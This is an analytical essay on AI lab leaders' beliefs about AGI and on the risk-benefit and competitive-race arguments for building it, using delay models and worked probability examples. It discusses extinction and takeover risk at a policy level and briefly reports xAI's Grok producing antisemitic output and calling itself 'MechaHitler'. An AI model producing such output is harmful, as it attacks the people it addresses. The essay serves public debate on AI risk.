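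This is strong evidence against a plan shared by the whole industry, but weaker evidence about the frontier labs. Microsoft sells software to cautious businesses and had plenty of money before the AI boom. A young company with huge losses has more use for the idea that its technology will change everything. However, the labs don't always use that idea when it would help them. In 2015, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but in November 2023 he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." OpenAI was growing quickly and needed enormous sums, so if the warnings were marketing, we would expect more of them at that point. His change of tone looks more like an ordinary executive's effort to reassure customers and regulators.

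### Do the executives share it?

Most of this evidence comes from researchers, whose fears their chief executives may not share. Coxon says the executives are afraid too. In posts quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives and senior researchers soften their wording for the press. Fortune (2026) reported that two current employees publicly backed some of Coxon's claims. One of them, Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Coxon and Marks have worked with the people they describe, so their accounts are better evidence than outsiders' guesses, but they too can only infer what their bosses believe.

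In November, other employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were worried that their companies' internal systems were becoming too powerful ever to release safely, and had started to suspect that their leaders were too focused on winning to care. Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, attributes this to an Axios report based on more than two dozen anonymous sources. Prompted by the same report, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the labs' technology, wrote in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (2026) that many people in the industry sounded "genuinely scared".

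Executives' private actions may reveal more about their beliefs than their speeches do. Herbst relays an Axios report from October that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for a public revolt after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even water. OpenAI said that its exercises cover many scenarios, none of which it treats as inevitable. Companies don't make such plans to impress customers, but the plans concern a disaster far short of extinction. The Jerusalem Post also reports that Anthropic plans to warn investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" when it sells shares to the public. This is weaker evidence, because companies routinely list everything that might go wrong when they offer shares, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

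Herbst also looked for a sign of belief that speakers would be less likely to control, by counting how often six people called AI "it" or "they" in long interviews. The four researchers said "they" about 40% of the time before the summer of 2026 and about 70% in September. Amodei and Altman said "they" 5% of the time. The idea is ingenious, but Herbst acknowledges that Palisade had asked some of the researchers directly about extinction, which may have prompted them to talk about AI as a group of agents. Executives could also call AI "it" and still fear it.

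The claim that the fear is a sales pitch looks wrong about many researchers and probably wrong about most lab leaders, though there is less evidence about the leaders. Sincere people can still be biased, and a leader can believe a warning and also find it useful.

### What conduct can reveal

People who distrust executives' words often look at how they spend money. An action is evidence of a belief only if people who hold the belief are more likely to take it than people who don't. In the form that statisticians use,

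odds after seeing the action = odds before × (chance a believer would do it ÷ chance a non-believer would do it).

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a lab expects AGI soon, and then sees it sign a huge contract for computing power. If, to use invented numbers, 90 percent of labs that expect AGI soon would sign and 60 percent of labs that don't would also sign, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 and the observer should now be 60 percent confident. The estimate rises by only 10 percentage points because most labs that don't expect AGI soon would have signed too.

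Inferring a lab's beliefs from its actions also requires separating those beliefs from its goals and resources. Two labs that expect AGI may buy the same chips, one to get rich and the other to protect the world. A lab that is short of cash may be unable to act on its forecast. And since no lab is certain about its timeline, even one that expects AGI soon has reason to prepare for it to come late.

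Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to a November 2026 securities filing reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at that rate. A firm that expected AI to stay about as useful as it is now could not sensibly have signed them.

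But a firm could doubt that AGI was near and still expect fast growth. Anthropic's revenue had risen about twelvefold in a year. If it only doubled each year, the total would pass $895 billion in about three years. Not all of that would be profit, but a company that expected only booming demand for coding tools and office assistants might have made similar commitments. According to the filing, the quarter's operating loss was mainly due to expensive short-term computing contracts, which suggests that Anthropic had reserved too little capacity earlier. Perhaps it had underestimated demand, or perhaps it couldn't yet afford to act on Amodei's forecasts.

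Anthropic's spending is good evidence that it expects much more capable AI, and modest evidence that it expects AGI soon. It isn't evidence of fear, since a company that thought AGI was perfectly safe would want the chips at least as much. If anything, commitments on this scale are a reason to doubt that Anthropic would readily stop training new models, because it will presumably have to pay many of the bills either way.

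**OpenAI's advertising.** In 2019 OpenAI wrote that the most obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). In early 2026 it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Skeptics can fairly ask why a company would build an advertising business, which takes years to mature, if it were about to create a system that could do most of the world's paid work.

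If OpenAI didn't expect AGI soon, it would certainly have sold advertisements, because ChatGPT has many users who pay nothing and cost money to serve. But if it did expect AGI soon, it would also need cash, perhaps more urgently, to pay for the computing power to get there before its rivals. Its advertising is therefore only slight evidence that it doesn't expect AGI soon. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI moved many of its best researchers to advertising, or accepted years of losses to build the business, because either would be much harder to explain as a way to fund a short race to AGI.

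For years, under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest early backer, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. This clause looks like a better test of OpenAI's beliefs than spending or advertising, because it was valuable only if AGI might arrive while the agreement was in force.

In 2019 OpenAI said that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. It kept the rights to AGI, which a firm that thought AGI was a fantasy could have sold to Microsoft too, even for a low price. OpenAI may have kept them because it thought they might be worth something or because it took seriously a mission to benefit everyone. It may also have simply liked how the clause sounded, since it gave up little by keeping rights to something that may never exist.

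According to documents reported by The Information, the parties agreed in 2023 to define AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. This is a strange definition because it measures profit rather than ability, so a system that made brilliant discoveries but little money would not qualify. AI Now treats it as proof that OpenAI's idea of AGI is commercial. But a contract needs a test that a court can apply, and the Charter's phrase about "most economically valuable work" would have invited lawsuits. The definition mainly shows that Microsoft wanted its return before it lost its rights.

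In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel confirmed AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. This is the best evidence in the clause's history that the companies believed what they said about AGI, because if both had thought it was decades away, they would have had little reason to negotiate over who would verify it.

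Six months later the clause was gone. Under the April 2026 terms, Microsoft keeps a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap. These payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the clause. A firm that didn't expect AGI before 2032 would gladly have given up a right it considered worthless in exchange for a cap on its payments and the freedom to license its technology to others.

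A firm that did expect AGI by then might have made the same trade. If both companies thought AGI was close, OpenAI would have valued the clause highly, but Microsoft would also have valued its removal highly and could have offered more for it. OpenAI may also have put little value on a right that no one could use until a panel agreed on what AGI meant. The sale shows that OpenAI preferred the new terms, but it is weak evidence of how likely either company thought AGI was.

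The trade matters more for OpenAI's mission than for its timeline. Under the original clause, Microsoft's commercial rights would have ended when AGI was achieved. Now, if AGI arrives when the lab leaders expect, Microsoft will still have years left on its license.

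## The argument that the benefits justify the risk

If lab leaders think AGI is near and dangerous, they need a reason to build it. The most direct one is that AGI could end most disease and poverty, so a company that exists to benefit humanity should build it soon, even at some risk. A lab that reasons this way isn't acting against its mission.

OpenAI took this position in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). It promised to operate as if the risks were existential, meaning that they threaten humanity's survival. But it thought the upside so great that stopping AGI's development forever was neither possible nor desirable. This is easy to agree with because it rejects only a permanent halt. Many critics want the labs to wait, and OpenAI's argument doesn't show why they should build AGI this decade instead.

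Amodei has described the benefits in most detail. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he guesses that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He thinks that roughly one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often years later than they could have, so a huge supply of brilliant AI researchers should make them much faster. He doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, because experiments and clinical trials would still take time. The results he considers likely include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious disease, cutting cancer deaths by 95 percent or more, and doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years.

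He is less confident about poverty, because intelligence can't solve corruption and weak institutions as readily as it can solve problems in biology. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. He also sees no strong reason to expect AI to favor peace or democracy, so the case for hurrying rests mostly on medicine.

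Amodei also writes in the essay that Anthropic talks more about risks than benefits because market forces make many of the benefits look inevitable, while people's choices can greatly change the risks. That is a sensible reason for the emphasis, but it weakens any single lab's argument that the benefits justify the risk. If a cure for cancer is coming anyway, Anthropic can take credit only for how much sooner it comes and for anything it does to make a good outcome more likely.

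Jaime Sevilla, director of the research group Epoch AI, supports faster AI development so that people can benefit earlier. He says that whether explosive growth comes in 10 years or 20 might make a big difference to some of his older relatives. He puts the chance that AI ends up bad for humans at 15 percent, though he worries more about concentrated power and a gradual loss of human influence than about a violent takeover. He would accept "a certain but not unbounded amount of risk" from going faster.

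### What a year's delay costs

About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 percent of the world's 8 billion. Suppose a successful AGI would prevent all of these deaths and a failed one would kill everybody. A year's delay would then benefit people now alive only if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

For example, suppose the chance of extinction is 10 percent if a lab launches AGI today. The expected number of deaths is 800 million. If the lab waits a year and the risk falls to 9 percent, 60 million people die while waiting and the launch kills another 715 million on average, for a total of 775 million. Waiting saves 25 million lives. If the risk falls only to 9.5 percent, the total is 814 million and waiting costs 14 million lives. (The exact threshold is a little below 0.75 points, because some of the people who die during the delay would have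 died in the catastrophe anyway.)

The threshold halves, to about 0.38 points, if AGI would prevent only half of all deaths. It falls further if AGI merely postpones death. Suppose people have 40 years left on average and AGI gives each person ten more. Someone who dies during the delay loses those ten years, but someone killed by AGI loses all fifty, so the threshold is 0.15 points. The threshold is highest if AGI ends aging, because people who die just before it arrives then lose almost as much as people killed by AGI would.

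Delaying AGI by a year would delay the cures it produces by a year, even if those cures take ten years to reach a village. The delay would do less harm if cures could come from another source. Specialized AI tools might provide some, although Amodei thinks the big gains need AI that does everything a biologist does, including designing and running experiments.

All these thresholds leave out people who don't exist yet. If extinction also prevents the lives of 8 billion future people, and they count equally, the original threshold drops from 0.75 to 0.38 percentage points. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) cites a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10 million billion people could live on Earth in the future. With that many lives at stake, preventing the 60 million deaths that occur in a year would justify an added extinction risk of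 only about six in a billion.

Defenders of speed often reply that nobody can predict the effects of today's choices over such periods. That is true of most choices, but extinction is an exception because we can confidently predict that it would leave no human descendants.

A better reply is that waiting has existential risks too, such as nuclear war or an engineered plague. If these carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year (an invented figure) and AGI would remove them, then a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk from AGI by at least 0.1 percentage points, however many future people we count. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger risks, so new safety techniques might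 only lead them to launch earlier.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom has since worked out a much fuller version of the calculation for people now alive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) likens building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, whereas critics often liken it to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, so not building superintelligence isn't safe either.

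He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes that everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

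The 97 percent figure sounds monstrous, and it would be if Bostrom were recommending it. It is only the point at which an immediate gamble becomes worse than *never* having superintelligence, and hardly anyone proposes never. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favor building it eventually. The more useful part of his paper is about when to launch if safety work keeps reducing the risk. In the basic version, the best delay in years is

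*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, *m*₀ is people's yearly chance of death before superintelligence and *m*₁ is their chance afterwards. If the formula gives zero or less, the model says to launch at once. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5 percent, to match 40 years of remaining life, and *m*₁ at about 0.07 percent.

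Suppose safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year. The best wait under the formula is about five weeks if the risk today is 10 percent, and about four years if it is 25 percent. In both cases the launch comes when the risk has fallen to 9.8 percent. Waiting longer would make the launch safer, but more people would die during the wait than the extra safety would save.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed annual death rate of 2.5 percent, which looks too high to me for short delays. It implies 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the number Bostrom cites. He gets it by assuming that everyone has the same chance of dying every year, but that chance is low for the young and much higher for the old. With the actual death rate of about 0.75 percent, the recommended delay rises from five weeks to five and a half years if the risk from AI starts at 10 percent,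 and from four years to almost ten if it starts at 25 percent. These delays are somewhat too long, because the death rate would rise as today's population aged. Even so, Bostrom's argument for people now alive can support a much longer delay than any lab has proposed.

In Bostrom's more elaborate models, discounting the future at 3 percent a year favors waiting somewhat longer, and so does the ordinary reluctance to gamble with one's life. If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, that favors launching sooner. Very slow safety progress also favors an early launch, because waiting then achieves little. He expects safety progress to be fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the real system. For many cases he therefore recommends "swift to harbor, slow to berth": moving quickly to AGI, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

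Häggström, a mathematician who writes on AI risk, was appalled. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way out, because readers will take away the case for speed and Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what follows if only existing people count. A commenter in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made the same complaint. Bostrom replied that counting only existing people wasn't the view he would endorse all things considered, but one part of a more plausible view. His 2014 book, as *Superintelligence 27* summarizes it, had already recognized that concern for present people favors speed. I think Bostrom's paper is legitimate philosophy, but a lab can't use its conclusion without also defending its assumptions, and a mission to benefit "all of humanity" doesn't obviously exclude everyone born after superintelligence is launched.

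### Would even a selfish person wait?

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, writes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the medical, economic and other direct benefits of advanced AI are serious but don't currently justify the existential risk of any company developing superintelligence. He puts the chance that the technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. In a footnote, he adds that even an entirely selfish person would probably do better to delay superintelligence by at least a few years so that researchers could learn to make it safer.

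He gives no calculation for this, but the simple case supports him. If the risk is 10 percent, a year of work has to remove only about a thirteenth of it to be worth the wait. Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Anyone who agrees, and who thinks the risk is anywhere near his old estimate, should want the delay for the sake of people now alive. Amodei can avoid this conclusion only if he now thinks the risk is very small or that a delay isn't possible.

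OpenAI's position has a similar weakness. Pachocki, its chief scientist, also argued in September that neither the industry nor governments were ready for the growing risks, as Fortune (2026) reported. A year of preparation is likely to achieve more when people are less prepared.

Bostrom's best answer is that real delays are less orderly than the ones in models. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones, drive development into secret military programs, or become permanent. On his assumptions, a permanent ban would deprive people now alive of about 97 percent of their potential life expectancy, which is nearly as bad for them as extinction. A one-year pause with a 1 percent chance of becoming permanent would therefore have to reduce the risk by roughly another percentage point to be worthwhile. This is a good reason to design a pause carefully and give it an end date, but a weaker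 reason for a lab not to slow down by itself, because it can speed up again.

### Bridges and ferries

Yudkowsky and Soares's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares the labs with civil engineers. According to *Making Sense of the Death Race*, engineers generally aim to keep a bridge's chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent is at least 10,000 times higher. A government would immediately close a bridge that was this likely to kill even one person.

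Bridge engineers can be so strict because delaying a bridge rarely kills anyone. Delay would matter more in a town whose only way across a river was a ferry, if ferry accidents drowned 0.75 percent of the townspeople each year. A bridge would end the drownings, but the whole town would be standing on it at the opening ceremony. If the engineers refused to open it until the chance of collapse was below 1 in 100,000, they might let hundreds of people drown for a tiny gain in safety.

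So the ordinary limit doesn't apply when not building also leads to deaths, but the story doesn't justify a 10 percent risk either. The engineers should keep working as long as another year would reduce the chance of collapse by more than the ferry's annual death rate. Once the chance of collapse is below 0.75 percent, another whole year can't be worth it, because too little risk is left to remove. At 10 percent, it could easily be worth it. If the town also cares about future generations, the engineers should work even longer.

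I find the second part of the comparison more troubling for the labs. Engineers can estimate a bridge's risk because people have built thousands of bridges, but nobody has built a superintelligence. The institute compares the labs' estimates to a first-time contractor's assurance that there is maybe a 20 percent chance of problems. If the true figure could be far higher or lower, it makes sense to test before deciding. When Bostrom adds safety tests to his model, the best policy is to launch soon if a system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. He points out that the tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

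A risk limit that sounds acceptable for one release may also be far too high for an industry. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 percent chance that AI causes human extinction, which he calls his "Faust parameter", because AI might save us from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them. The risks are probably not independent, since surviving one release is evidence about the risk of the next. But a lab that uses the benefit argument should apply it to the whole path to superintelligence, and count the benefits of AGI only once.

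### Who agreed to the operation?

A surgeon who thinks an operation is worth the risk still has to ask the patient. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent, an omission Häggström calls "shockingly elitist". In August 2025, just before OpenAI released GPT-5, Häggström observed that Altman had asked few if any of the world's eight billion other people for permission to risk their lives.

Consent matters in part because people have different interests in when AGI arrives. Bostrom puts the yearly chance of death for a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country at 0.05 to 0.08 percent. Such a person should accept a year's delay for a tenth of the safety gain that the average person would need. Someone with a terminal illness might reasonably want AGI immediately, despite almost any risk. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favors speed, because the old, sick and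 poor have less to lose and less time to wait. That may be right, but a lab that acts on it is choosing between groups of people who did not appoint it to make that choice.

The rules of medical consent can't simply be extended to the whole world because, as Häggström accepts, no large project could go ahead if every person had a veto. He asks instead for democratic consent, meaning at least a solid majority of the world's population. He suspects that most people would be baffled by the idea that a chance of living to 1,000 could outweigh even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse. He may well be right, and he cites polls suggesting that most people in the West want to slow the AI race. But just as using ChatGPT isn't informed consent to superintelligence, answering a short poll isn't informed consent to a delay.

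One reply is that the dying haven't consented to a delay either, and that waiting condemns those AGI would have cured. People who see no moral difference between killing someone and failing to save them will find this persuasive. Most people see a difference, and the law usually does too. A company may not expose a stranger to a deadly risk just because doing so could save someone else. Even people who see no difference have a reason to ask the public, because how much risk a longer life is worth depends on what people want, and a chief executive has no special knowledge of that.

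The labs' defenders and critics partly agree about who should decide whether to take the risk. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that there should be "public consultation for major decisions". Sevilla said that it shouldn't be his place to make such a decision unilaterally. Carlsmith thinks that no private company should be able to impose this kind of risk on every living person. But there is no procedure for the world to give or refuse consent to AGI, and if one lab stopped to wait for one, its competitors might continue.

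## The argument that someone else would build it anyway

If one lab stopped to ask the world's permission and its competitors carried on, the world might get AGI at almost the same time, from people who hadn't asked. Carlsmith, who doesn't think the benefits of superintelligence currently justify the risk, thinks the only viable justifications for trying to build it appeal to the possibility that someone else will build it anyway. This is a counterfactual argument, because it compares what happens if a lab builds AGI with what would happen if it didn't:

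1. Someone will build AGI whether or not this lab takes part.
2. Some builders are more careful than others, and a catastrophe is less likely if a careful one builds AGI.
3. By competing, a careful lab makes it more likely that a careful builder gets there first, or that its rivals become more careful.
4. Its competing doesn't add enough danger to cancel this gain.

Therefore a careful lab lowers the total risk by competing, even if what it builds is dangerous.

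People often leave out the fourth step. Without it, the argument shows only that it would be better for a careful lab to win than a careless one, which is not a reason to speed up the race.

### Anthropic's version and Musk's

Anthropic's version is a conditional bet in its January 2026 constitution for Claude. Askell and Carlsmith argue that if powerful AI is coming anyway, careful labs shouldn't leave the frontier to less careful ones. Anthropic wouldn't have to finish first, because a lab at the frontier could also lower the risk by influencing laws and its rivals' habits.

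Later in the document, Anthropic says that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. Its strategy is a response to a world that is handling AI badly, and the case for it would weaken if the world did better. Anthropic also says that it still takes full responsibility for its actions, which rules out using the argument to claim that nobody is to blame for AGI because it was coming anyway.

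Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started his own lab, xAI, has given a weaker version of this argument. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes him as saying in June 2025 that he had dragged his feet on AI until he realized it was happening with or without him. "So you can either be a spectator or a participant", he said, and he preferred to participate. In *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, Hetzner (2025) reported that the next month Musk predicted AI would most likely be good for humanity, but added that if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". His reasoning is almost the same as Carlsmith's example of a bad justification, that others will build it anyway "and I want to be part of the action".

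In his 2025 remarks, Musk gives only the first step of the argument, that AGI is coming whatever he does. If that is true, his joining in might do little harm, but it doesn't follow that it does any good.

In August 2026, Elon Musk told the staff of Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX had just bought, that AI would inevitably become too advanced for people to control, and that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, therefore had to build it first. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, objected that if nobody can control it, it shouldn't matter who builds it first. This is a good objection to the remark as reported, but Musk gave a better argument in an October interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, translated by the Chinese site Huxiu. He said that no individual could stop the race, and that taking part might give him a practical way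 to correct its course. He also thinks an AI that cares about truth and is curious about the universe would value human civilization. If he is right, how an uncontrolled AI treats people could still depend on who built it. But the builder would have to know how to reliably give an AI such a character, which is much of the alignment problem.

### A worked example

Suppose a careful lab would carry a 10 percent risk of catastrophe if it built AGI first, and its rivals would carry a 20 percent risk. If the careful lab stays out, the total risk is 20 percent. If it enters and has a 40 percent chance of being first, the total is

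0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%.

Its entry seems to lower the risk by 4 percentage points. But another competitor may also make everyone hurry. If this adds *x* points to the risk whoever wins, the total is 16 + *x*, and entry helps only while *x* is below 4. More generally, entry helps if

*x* < *p* × (*r* − *c*),

where *p* is the careful lab's chance of being first, *r* is its rivals' risk and *c* is its own.

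The result also depends on whom the lab displaces. Suppose two rivals are equally likely to win and carry risks of 12 and 28 percent, which still average 20. The total risk falls to 12.8 percent if the careful lab's 40 percent chance of winning comes entirely from the more dangerous rival, but only to 19.2 percent if it comes entirely from the safer one. In the second case, a speed-up that adds one percentage point of risk makes entry harmful. This matters for Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. If it mainly draws researchers and customers who would otherwise have gone to another lab with a serious safety team, it does less good than the simple example suggests.

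A careful lab can also reduce risk without winning if rivals copy its methods, which is the "race to the top" that Anthropic hopes for. If this lowers the rivals' risk from 20 to 17 percent, the total risk is 14.2 percent, and entry is worthwhile as long as *x* is below 5.8.

Even when entering the race is better than staying out, full speed may not be the best pace. Suppose full speed gives the careful lab its 40 percent chance but adds 3 points to everyone's risk, for a total of 19. If a slower pace gives it a 30 percent chance and adds only 1 point, the total is 18. The counterfactual argument would then support entering the race at the slower pace.

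### What bears on the numbers

Public estimates of the risk are of little use for comparing labs. Musk has put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20 percent, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*. That figure and Amodei's old estimate of 10 to 25 percent are for AI as a whole, but the example depends on how much safer one builder is than another.

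Labs differ in how careful they are. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, attacked Jews and called itself "MechaHitler", and Hetzner wrote that Musk had put speed before safety to overtake OpenAI. The incident was far from a catastrophe, but it suggests that xAI hadn't checked its product very well.

Carlsmith gives a reason to think the gap is smaller than it looks. He says neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. The best plan he knows of is to get lucky or to have AI systems solve the problem. A careful lab might be better at using AI systems' help and quicker to notice when it wasn't working, but if every lab is counting on luck, care makes less difference. If the careful lab's true risk were 18 percent rather than 10, its entry would lower the total by only 0.8 points before counting any speed-up.

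A 40 percent chance of being first is generous for any one company. If three labs were equally likely to win, each would have a 33 percent chance, and the limit on *x* would fall to 3.3 points. A lab that is well behind has a much weaker case. Musk told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. A lab with only a 5 percent chance of being first would lower the total risk by just half a point, even if it were twice as safe as its rivals.

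The speed-up is the hardest number to estimate, but it can be expressed in years. If safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year (an invented rate), getting AGI a year early raises the risk from 16 to 20 percent, which cancels the gain from the lab's entry. If safety work removes only a tenth each year, the lab could bring AGI forward by about two years before its entry did more harm than good.

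The shorter the timeline to AGI, the less a lab can speed up its arrival by competing. This strengthens the lab's case for competing, unless a year of safety work also becomes more valuable. Amodei thinks a year of safety work has become more valuable, because researchers finally have models worth studying.

A lab can speed up the race by funding its rivals as well as through its own research. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, which would make it SpaceX's biggest customer, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026). That gives the owner of a rival lab $15 billion a year from a company that justifies its existence by arguing that its rivals are less safe. Musk mocked Anthropic for possibly creating the superintelligence it fears.

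Rivals can also learn directly from a leader's models. The Decoder reports that Musk, at the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, admitted that xAI "partly" distills OpenAI's models, meaning it trains its own models on their outputs. A careful lab that releases a better model may be improving the models of the competitors it is trying to beat.

### The careful labs helped start the race

Critics object that the safety-minded labs created much of the competition they now cite as their reason to compete. Musk testified that OpenAI's founders made it a non-profit because he was worried about safety and didn't want companies like Google to be the only ones controlling AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Some of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic, which they intended to be safer. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018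 and founded xAI in 2023. By then, the companies trying to build AGI included OpenAI and Anthropic, both founded by people who expected others to build it anyway.

Anthropic's founders had also greatly sped up the field before they left OpenAI. Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. In 2020 he, Jared Kaplan and other future founders of Anthropic published research on scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and size, so competitors could see roughly how to build better ones. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic's researchers played "a meaningful role in accelerating capabilities", and gives Amodei's early GPT work as his example.

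The usual reply is that other companies would soon have done the same. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design the GPT models depend on, and Google had far more money than OpenAI. But Google's leaders didn't make large language models an urgent priority until ChatGPT succeeded in late 2022. Someone would probably have scaled up language models eventually, but it could have taken several more years. If each year of safety work removed a fifth of the remaining risk, as in the invented example, three more years would remove almost half of it. The real benefit would probably have been smaller, because researchers would have spent those years without capable models to study.

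A better reply is that a lab can't undo the acceleration it has already caused. Suppose the careful lab in the example added 5 points to everyone's risk by entering. The total became 21 percent rather than 20, so entering was a mistake. If it now quits and the 5 points remain, the risk rises to 25 percent, so quitting would also be a mistake. So someone can consistently believe that nobody should have founded Anthropic and that it shouldn't close now.

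This reply is flawed because a lab can reuse it every year. The lab speeds up the race, treats the damage as done, and then has the same reason to continue. To use the argument honestly, a lab has to count the acceleration it will cause from now on. Amodei's admission that a leading company "accelerates the field" applies to what Anthropic is doing now as well as to what its founders did in 2020.

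Anthropic once seemed more willing to limit this effect. Carlsmith says there is some evidence that its early investors thought it had committed not to push the frontier, which would conflict with what it does now. He thinks its reluctance was sincere, because it made sacrifices to hold back, and that giving up a sincere reluctance is different from breaking a promise. Even on his charitable account, Anthropic held back when it was small and stopped as the competition grew. The counterfactual argument can justify that change only if the new pace helped safety more than it hurt it.

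### Every lab thinks it is the careful one

At his trial, Musk warned of a future like the *Terminator* films and said, "If we build the robots, I can make sure that they're safe" (quoted in The Decoder). OpenAI's founders thought they would be safer than Google, and Anthropic's thought they would be safer than OpenAI, but they and Musk can't all have been right about who was the safest.

Suppose four labs each estimate their own risk at 10 percent and everyone else's at 20, but the actual risk is 20 percent for all four. Each believes that it has a good chance of winning and that its entry will add only 1 point to the overall risk, so each concludes that it should enter. Together they raise the overall risk from 20 to 24 percent. The labs that enter are also likely to be the ones that overrate themselves, because people who are more modest about their abilities would see less reason to start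 a lab.

Commercial pressure makes it harder to rely on good intentions. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports Musk's argument that the only way to keep AI from "killing us all" is to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it. He later acknowledged that xAI is for-profit, and answered "Yes" when OpenAI's lawyer asked whether it therefore had the safety risk that a for-profit structure creates. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026) reports that the judge thought it "ironic" that Musk was building a company in the same field despite the dangers he described.

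Some labs may still be safer than others. If ten drivers all say they are better than average, some of them are right, and their driving records help to show which. Outsiders can compare the labs' tests, security and conduct when safety costs them money. In September 2026, Musk proposed that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and leading Chinese developers examine one another's models before release (International Business Times, *AI's Biggest Companies Are Calling For A Slowdown*, 2026). Rivals have a strong incentive to find one another's faults, so their tests could be better evidence than a lab's opinion of itself.

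Carlsmith felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than he would have joining some of its competitors, and thinks the AI industry would be worse without it. But he notes that this comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, since some might be improving safety at OpenAI or Google, or advising governments. He also distrusts arguments for Anthropic that depend on its doing the right thing even when that would cripple it commercially. That matters because the outcome of a close race depends on how a lab behaves when caution could mean losing, and a lab's 10 percent may only describe how it behaves under less pressure.

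### The appeal to China

People in American labs often say that if they don't build AGI, China will. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, written from Yudkowsky and Soares's side of the debate, objects that OpenAI's founders didn't say this when OpenAI began, and that the argument fits badly with China's public position as of mid-2025. It also argues that if people truly thought racing and losing to China would both be horrible, they would at least raise the idea of an international treaty.

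Worry about China can be a good reason to build AGI even though it is a newer one. In 2015 OpenAI's founders were worried about Google, and few people would have named a Chinese company as the likely builder of AGI. By July 2026 Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were closing the gap with American ones, according to Axios (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). Anyone who revises their views as events change would worry more about China now than in 2015.

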